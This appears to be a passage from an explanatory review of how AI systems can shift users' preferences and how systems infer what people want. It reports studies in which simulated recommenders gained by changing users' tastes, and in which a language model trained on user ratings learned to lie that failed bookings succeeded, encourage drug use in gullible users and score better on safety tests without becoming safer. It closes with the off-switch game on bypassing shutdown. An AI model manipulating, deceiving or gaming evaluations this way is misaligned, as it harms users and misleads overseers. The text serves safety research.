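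Theorem 1 of the same paper gives a condition under which the incentive must appear. It assumes a finite model in which actions have certain results and the person has two possible selves, an original self a and an influenced self b. One action, available in some state the system can reach, turns a into b, and nothing turns b back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s and self θ, when each step gets its score from the self who lives through it. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. If some policy π satisfies

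r̄(π, s′, b) − max r̄(π′, s₀, a) > ε

where the maximum is over policies π′ that never influence the person and ε is a small positive number, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the system plans far enough ahead.

A system can gain by changing someone because it loses points for the change only once but earns more at every later step. Suppose Alice gives the system 5 points a day as she is and would give 6 after a change, but changing her would lose it 40 points in bad ratings. Over H days, leaving her alone earns 5H and changing her earns 6H − 40, so changing her earns more once H exceeds 40. If she resisted ten times as hard, making the loss 400 points, changing her would still earn more after 400 days.

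### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve it

The theorem seems to imply that the system should have a short horizon, counting only the next few steps. This removes some of its influence on the person. A system can't learn a ten-step plan if training rewards it for only two steps, and it has no reason to accept a lower reward now for a later gain it doesn't count.

A recommender that maximises only today's engagement can reduce engagement over time. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news today but leaves the reader disillusioned. Suppose a trusting reader adds 5 points a day to the recommender's score when shown ordinary news and 8 when shown clickbait, while a disillusioned reader adds 1 for either. A recommender that counts only today's points shows clickbait and scores 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 over ten days, whereas showing ordinary news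 every day would score 50. Over a longer horizon, the recommender's score includes the effect of lost trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Even with a longer horizon, the recommender can still gain by showing clickbait at the end. If it plans for exactly ten days, its best plan, at 53 points, is nine days of news followed by one of clickbait, because the damage comes after the tenth day. It avoids clickbait altogether only if it keeps extending its plan as the days pass.

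Bob's case is the opposite, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist increases the system's reward only over three steps or more. With these invented numbers, looking exactly two steps ahead would happen to avoid both problems. But an assistant that helps with news, diet, money and friendships will have some ways of influencing a person that increase its reward quickly and others that do so slowly, and no single horizon rules out both.

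### A penalty on induced change

Another approach is to predict how a system would change people and penalise it for those changes. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2022 with simulated users of a recommender. Each user's taste was represented by an angle, and users engaged more with items that matched their taste more closely. All users started with tastes near 130°. Users with tastes near either of two other angles chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there.

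The penalised recommender still earned points for engagement, but also for how well its items would have suited two other versions of the user: the user's initial self, and the self who would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. The second stood in for natural change. All three scores counted equally. The table shows how each recommender did by each standard. Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

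| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but by moving users to tastes their initial selves did not share. The penalised version's high total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it on that total. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. A company that earns its money from engagement might well refuse to accept that loss.

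Companies can't see people's tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to predict tastes from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. Recommenders trained against this model had true totals of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the total without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A developer could safely use such a model to compare two recommenders, but might approve a bad one if the only test was whether its estimated total passed a fixed threshold.

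The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation benefited the system, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of every real setting. "Natural" also only loosely describes what happens to someone who sees random items.

### Training on users' approval

Language models can produce similar problems with almost no planning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model is small and now old, and it had already had safety training. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

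In a further test, as few as 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model still learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It gave them the harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Judged only by the model's score, this looks like successful personalisation.

Mixing standard safety data into the training material did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the material. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead. Tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often failed to detect the harm, and models trained with safety data could score better on them without being less harmful.

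The model mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, without changing what they wanted. It came closest to changing people when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the risks, and many more of these users went ahead. But in that simulation users enjoyed the result and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

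### What conversations do to real people

A system can gain from changing people only if its behaviour changes them and they reward it for that behaviour. Recent studies with real people have found some evidence of both.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one the researchers had made less sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model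 more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

The experiment compared two chatbots, so it can't show how much either one affected people relative to no conversation. It also measured intentions just after the chat, not whether anyone apologised.

Ratings from ordinary use are consistent with this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing a series of romantic messages for someone to send. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. In a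 separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with such potential received more thumbs-up than average.

The conversations rarely showed what happened next. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, including people who regretted sending messages the AI had written. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, though someone whose values had shifted might have no reason to mention it. They also accept that people may like to defer to the AI, which need not harm them.

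Some experiments measure changes in values directly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated low and a more lenient view of acts they had rated high. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings of acts people discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

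The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so some of this change could be the usual tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme when people answer again. The researchers report further analyses that rule this out, but the sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter ratings. They had also instructed the chatbot to persuade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which the chatbots had no such instruction. In it, 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas, either after chatting with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner" or after reading a fixed AI-written reply. It reports that the conversations temporarily shifted people's values towards a more personal focus.

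An AI company would benefit most from people coming to prefer AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose AI afterwards, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

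This may partly be a change of belief, perhaps a correct one, as people learn that AI is better at emotional support than they had assumed. But nobody had to design the change, and a person who confides in friends less often may later find it harder to start again. The closest real case of a system benefiting from its influence on people is still OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. None of these studies shows a deployed system learning to change what people value because the change raised its score.

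### When is it acceptable to change someone?

A rule against all influence would forbid teaching, therapy and the nudges Diana gets from her AI trainer. Suppose the trainer has two equally effective ways to get her to run. It can remind her that she planned to, or falsely tell her that missing one session will undo a month of training.

A method can get Diana to do what she originally wanted and still be unacceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he had wished, but rates his situation at −5, down from −1.

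### Legitimate change

Human values are malleable and AI systems will affect them, so Nora Ammann argues in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* that designers need to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Ammann judges a change by how it comes about, and considers it less legitimate the more the process weakens the person's ability to examine it, resist it or alter its course. Preventing a legitimate change is also a failure, so a trainer that kept Diana exactly as she is would not be safe by this standard.

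The reminder passes, since Diana can consider it and still stay on the couch. The false warning fails, because she can't properly weigh a made-up reason. A trainer that made its nudges hard to switch off would also fail, even if all its messages were true.

A developer would have to measure Diana's ability to object, which her satisfaction doesn't show. They could check whether users know what the trainer is trying to change, whether those who want to stop manage to, and whether those who continue can give their own reasons. Slow change is harder to detect. If a year of nudges left Diana less inclined to question the trainer, she might sincerely agree with it and pass every check.

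### Symmetrical persuasion

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a forum post, proposes a test that is simpler to state. In a discussion about values, the person and the AI should be about equally likely to change their minds, and any changes should be slow. The AI should supply accurate facts and valid inferences but leave the choice of values to the person. One commenter objects that this amounts to Yudkowsky's proposal about people's idealised wishes. The author answers that in this proposal the AI never predicts or drives a change in anyone's values.

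The symmetry requirement does little to protect Diana. A trainer could satisfy it by giving in to her on half of all evenings and using false warnings on the other half. But the requirement of accurate facts rules out those warnings. Symmetry also allows two parties to change each other equally and both end up wrong, as in Rorty's warning about shared delusion.

Asymmetry can still be a useful warning sign. A developer could record each side's position before and after many conversations, and separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. A well-informed trainer should persuade Diana more often than she persuades the trainer on facts. But if her view of how much exercise matters moved towards the trainer's forty times in a year, and the trainer's moved towards hers twice, somebody should find out why.

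### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system shapes preferences, which they divide into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system should try to improve the person's well-being, but only with policies that meet five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | What to measure for Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit | How often her urges, goals and values favour different choices |
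| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction, judged by the person at the end, stays below a limit | Whether she then wishes the trainer had acted differently |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | Her liking for exercise, compared with that of similar people without the trainer |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences are not expected to grow | Her beliefs about the benefits and risks of exercise, compared with the evidence |
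| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her wishes are, the more the system protects her options | How sure the user model is, and what she could still choose to do |

The criteria work best together. Reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as final reward, because a trainer could change Diana so that she approves of it. Bounded influence limits how much the trainer can change her before she judges it. Epistemic integrity rules out the false warning if it leaves her with worse beliefs, whatever she thinks of the trainer afterwards.

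Bounded influence is the most precise of the five, and its formula has odd results. It limits the total

Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

where π₀ is the baseline policy, E is the expected value, d is a measure of distance and B is the budget. Suppose Diana's liking for exercise would stay at 4 out of 10 without the trainer. If the trainer raises it to 6 for 100 days, the total is 200. If a health scare raises it to 10 for five days and then wears off, the total is only 30. A budget of 100 would permit the scare and forbid the lasting improvement. Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at any one moment, which could stop the scare, but the improvement would still use up the budget simply by lasting.

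The formula also compares only averages. A trainer equally likely to leave Diana at 1 or at 7 would give an expected value of 4, the same as the baseline, so it would count as having no influence. Comparing the whole distribution of outcomes, as the inequality between probabilities does, would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran say they have left such choices open, including the limits and the baseline. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and they accept that comparing with no intervention is wrong where someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For Diana, the baseline could be no trainer or a good human trainer, and the second would allow much more influence.

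### Socioaffective alignment

The proposals so far are ways to judge particular arguments or changes, but people also change for the sake of a relationship. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues ask how a system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user. They draw on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get short-term reward in ways that harm the person's long-term well-being.

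Suppose Diana's trainer only tells her the truth, but is so warm that she runs to avoid disappointing it. She may be fitter but have less autonomy than before. If she also stops running with a friend because the trainer is easier company, she has lost some connection with other people. A test of whether the trainer's statements are true wouldn't detect either loss.

A small study of an exercise-coaching chatbot shows why a developer should measure more than whether people exercise. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares empathetic and unempathetic versions of the chatbot. The 13 people who completed the study kept exercising with either version, but the empathetic one did more to raise their intention to follow its suggestions and their confidence that they could. The added confidence is a gain in competence, but the added willingness to follow the chatbot could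 be either trust or dependence, and the sample is far too small to tell which.

To help tell the two apart, a developer could pause the trainer for a month for some randomly chosen users who agree to it. If they keep running, still feel able to plan their own exercise and see as much of their friends as before, the trainer has probably helped them become more capable. If they stop at once and miss the trainer more than the running, it has probably made them dependent on it. The developer should also keep the results out of the trainer's reward. Otherwise it might learn to do well in the month the developer is watching, much as Williams and colleagues' models improved on safety tests without becoming safer.

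## How wrong can a system's picture of a person be?

A developer can't tell whether a trainer has changed what Diana wants without knowing what she wanted before. Alice's assistant has a similar problem, because it acts on its user model, which may not match her wishes. The assistant can have too little data, the data can fit several pictures of her equally well, or the assistant can make a false assumption about how she chooses. Watching her for longer reliably fixes only the first of these problems.

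When Alice craved a burger, a two-day delay reduced the value of feeling better from 10 to about 3.3, below the burger's 4. By the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, she orders the burger 66% of the time. Suppose the assistant uses the same formula but wrongly assumes that delays make no difference to her. After ten such evenings, its estimate of how much more she values the burger has a standard error of about 0.7, so it can hardly tell which option she prefers. After 1,000 evenings, the estimate is close to 0.67 in the burger's favour, with a standard error of 0.07. She actually values feeling better by 6 more than the burger, so the extra data have only made the assistant more confident in a wrong answer.

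Misspecification is a false assumption built into the user model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from partial identifiability, where several reward functions would produce the same behaviour. Alice may order salad from a certain café because she likes salad, or because no other place delivers by seven. Both explanations predict the same orders until a burger bar opens that also delivers by seven. Some ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all her rewards would leave her ranking of the options unchanged. New circumstances can often, but not always, resolve the rest.

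### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two parts. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The planner p is their way of choosing, including all their skills and biases, and it turns wants into behaviour. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

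A system that watches a person observes only their behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. It still can't work out the person's reward function, R, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the same behaviour. If a planner p and R explain what someone does, so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. A person who wants money and chooses well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants to be poor and always chooses what works against that wish.

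The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. Alice picks salad 73% of the time if b is 1 and salad is worth 1 more to her than a burger, and also if b is −1 and salad is worth 1 less. Value learning normally assumes b is positive, which is sensible, but no record of her meals could justify that assumption.

Opposite desires can lead to the same behaviour, even when people act sensibly on what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a full house decides to stay in the hand. Her opponent can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. An observer could learn more by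 watching her play other hands, but only by assuming a good deal about how people behave.

These errors could lead to very bad outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best outcome available and the one a system achieves. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

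### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces p and R, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that Alice wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only wish at every moment is to do exactly what she is doing. A third is that she wishes at every moment to do anything else, and always picks what she wants least.

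The reason is that every correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. Each absurd one contains that information and only a few more lines of code, so no other correct explanation can be much shorter than an absurd one. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing also adds little more than two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

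A sensible account of Alice is probably longer, since it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a figure for each. Their claim that a sensible account is longer is a conjecture, which they support with arguments. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

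Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest a solution. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Behaviour alone can't explain this agreement, so people must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". For example, they might assume that people usually try to get what they want, and that someone who says "I wish I hadn't" regrets something. Such assumptions immediately rule out the absurd explanations. Language models have probably absorbed many of them from human writing, so Alice's assistant is unlikely to conclude that she hates everything she orders.

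Assumptions that rule out absurd pictures of a person can still lead a system to a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An assistant could therefore misread Alice by applying assumptions that work for somebody else.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any usable model of how people choose will be wrong in some respects, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward inferred from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) compare the sizes of these two errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward with parameters θ and measure the error in the model by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another.

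The first main result is that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there could be a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as you like, but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers, but hugely overvalues a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that this hardly affects the person's choices overall. But if the system sees only one choice and it falls in that range, the system infers that the person prefers high numbers.

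Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, because the quirk occurs exactly where the observations are. They prove a more hopeful result under two conditions. The data must single out one best θ, and the probabilities of choices must be "strongly log-concave" in θ. Roughly, this means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

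where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Halving the error in the model halves this bound.

The bound can still be very loose. Suppose a person has two actions, no reward exceeds 1, and the system assumes the person values a reward one step later at 0.99 of its full value, when the correct figure is 0.98. Hong and colleagues' formula then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 200. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary settings. In a small maze they describe, going up is the best move when θ is low or high but not when it is in between.

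Their experiments are more encouraging than the worst case. They simulated people who were short-sighted or had false beliefs about their surroundings, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the estimate of θ. They also recorded ten people playing a lunar-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed expert play would misjudge where they were trying to land, but the estimate improved steadily as the model of the players became more accurate. This was an easy test, since the system had only one number to learn and the ten players' recordings were pooled into a single model.

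Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for guarantees that hold for every possible reward function, and find few. A system that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no error in that assumption. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about b, and so about how careless Alice is, and still rank every policy correctly. If it only needs to identify the best policies, it is enough that she takes the best actions more often than the others and sometimes takes each of the others. Another common model, in which people seek reward while acting as randomly as they can, falls between these two in how much error it tolerates.

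None of these models is robust to errors about how people value the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, score the difference between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions score about 0.5. If the system is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, γ (how much a reward counts when it comes one step later), or about what people's actions lead to, the difference between the reward function it infers and the person's true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

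Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives Alice 900 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If γ is 0.9, the two cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0). An assistant that assumes this γ can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes the café points, so it might include them in its estimate. But if her γ is really 0.91, the points add up to −10 per visit. If her other choices are worth only a point or two, the café would dominate the assistant's plans for her. With larger point values, a much smaller error in γ would have the same effect.

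Nobody has wishes like these, and a system that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate accept this, but point out that the person's true reward function must then be among those the system considers. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward. By that measure, multiplying every reward by ten counts as a large error even though no rankings change, and reversing very small rewards counts as a tiny one even though it reverses every ranking.

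Hong and colleagues show that better models of people can help, but Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggest that effort should go into identifying a person's biases. Which bias the person had mattered comparatively little as long as the system knew it, while treating every bias as random error did far more damage. For example, an assistant can learn a lot from Alice's evening orders if it knows she is short-sighted at that time of day, but it will learn the wrong thing if it takes them at face value.

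### How closely simulations match real people

Researchers have measured these errors by asking a system to answer as a particular person would and comparing its answers with that person's own. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This standard is sensible because no system should predict people's answers better than they repeat them. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a system with this score would match 68% of their answers, not 85%.

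The score also doesn't show how much the interviews helped, because a system could do fairly well by giving everyone the most common answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job. Its "digital twins" were language models, each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the system tells people apart.

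| What the system knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins scored 0.119 above random answers, but a language model given no information about the person scored 0.105 above random. Detailed answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts alone, but they did help the system rank people. Suppose two people of similar age and background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A system given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are wrong by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

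The twins varied less than the people they represented in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those the language model gave with no personal information than to the real person's. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. They also answered factual questions perfectly when the people themselves did not. An assistant with this fault might overestimate what Alice knows, for example by assuming that she has read the small print.

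Peng and colleagues say that Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. The two studies also calculate correlation differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1, and the best of those reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins that ran on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did no better. All of these models are now about a year old or older.

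A later paper, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), repeats the warning about averages. It finds that models answering personality questionnaires often stay close to what they would predict for people in general, so a low average error doesn't show that they have captured an individual. GPT-4, an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a small system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. But even an assistant that knew exactly how women of Alice's age tend to vote, eat and spend could order Alice a dinner she doesn't want.

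### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

People who have known someone for decades make mistakes too. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies that tested such predictions. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates, usually relatives, separately guessed their answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers.

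*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares a set of studies in which the median agreement was 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. One of those studies found that earlier discussion helped. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that discussion only makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

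A percentage like 68% means little without a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted correctly whether the patient would want the drug 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could have done better by always answering yes. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

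κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would give 95.1% agreement here, so kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.18. For a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

These studies also treat the patient's own answer as correct, though it concerns an imagined illness and might be different next month. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the patient's inconsistency rather than the relative's mistakes. Some surrogates may also not be trying to predict the patient's answer. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

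### AI patient preference predictors

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could help predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, large numbers of people would be surveyed about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences. The model, called a patient preference predictor, would then use the answers of people similar to the patient to estimate the patient's wishes. Rid and Wendler expected it to be at least as accurate as relatives for an average person.

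Critics reply that a decision about someone's life should reflect their own values, not the habits of people of the same age or religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as messages or social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this version as well, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the general idea, partly because relatives predict patients' wishes poorly and find the responsibility very stressful.

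Families may be willing to use a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they wanted surrogates to decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use it, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

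Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately a personalised predictor matches real patients' choices. Until someone does, the digital twin results are a reason to doubt that accuracy, since adding hundreds of personal answers to a few demographic facts improved predictions almost not at all. A patient's own writing about illness might be more informative than general survey answers, but a developer would have to show that. A fair test would compare the predictor with the patient's relatives, a model that uses only demographics, and a rule that gives everyone the most popular answer. It would also ask patients the same questions twice, to see how accurate any predictor could be.

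### When the picture decides what the person sees

Asking the person will usually reveal whether a survey prediction is wrong. An assistant's predictions are harder to check because the assistant acts on them, and its actions affect the evidence it later receives.

Suppose the assistant offers Alice only salad and burgers because it has wrongly concluded that she doesn't care for soup. Because it never offers soup, it will get few signs of its mistake. It does worse if it records only what she chose and not what it offered, and so treats soup as one of her options. It would then calculate that, if she liked all three equally, the chance of her never choosing soup in twenty dinners would be (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. The assistant therefore becomes almost certain that she dislikes soup, even though she was never offered it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing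 that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for reward learning.

Persuasion can create false evidence too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like them. As with the poker player, the behaviour alone doesn't show whether people wanted the products and chose sensibly, or whether the advertisements overrode their judgment without changing their wishes. A system that always assumes people choose sensibly will count its own manipulation as successful value learning.

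A system's measured accuracy can even rise as its picture of a person gets worse. An assistant that offers Alice only salad and burgers will never receive an order for soup, and if she grows used to choosing between the two, its predictions may look excellent. An error may also leave no evidence at all, as when a patient preference predictor wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and the doctors let the patient die.

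To break the circle, the assistant needs evidence that doesn't depend on its picture of Alice. It should occasionally make a random offer, and it should record what it offered as well as what she chose. Its developers can test its predictions on meals she orders without its help. Alice's corrections help too, as long as the assistant doesn't treat her months of ordering salads as proof that she is mistaken.

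## Does doubt about the person keep a system open to correction?

Alice's corrections can fix an assistant's mistaken view of what she wants only if the assistant acts on them. An assistant that is certain what she wants has no reason to, because by its own estimate a correction can only make things worse for her, whereas one that is unsure can treat the correction as evidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have built a theory of safe assistance on this difference. Critics doubt that an assistant will still be unsure when people need to correct it.

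### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone who gets on with a task while a system watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the two into partners. In their model, an early form of what researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the reward

R(s, h, r; θ)

where s is the state of the world, h and r are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward either separately.

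In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

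People who know that a system is learning from them have a reason to act differently to teach it, and a system that ignores this will misread them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a block-building task in which only the human knows the target shape, and warns that if the human builds as usual, without trying to teach, the robot may never become sure of the shape.

### The off-switch game

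*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Acting immediately represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

Suppose Alice's assistant could move her dinner with friends to make room for a training session. It estimates that the change is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to her, and she knows which. Moving the dinner without asking has an expected value of

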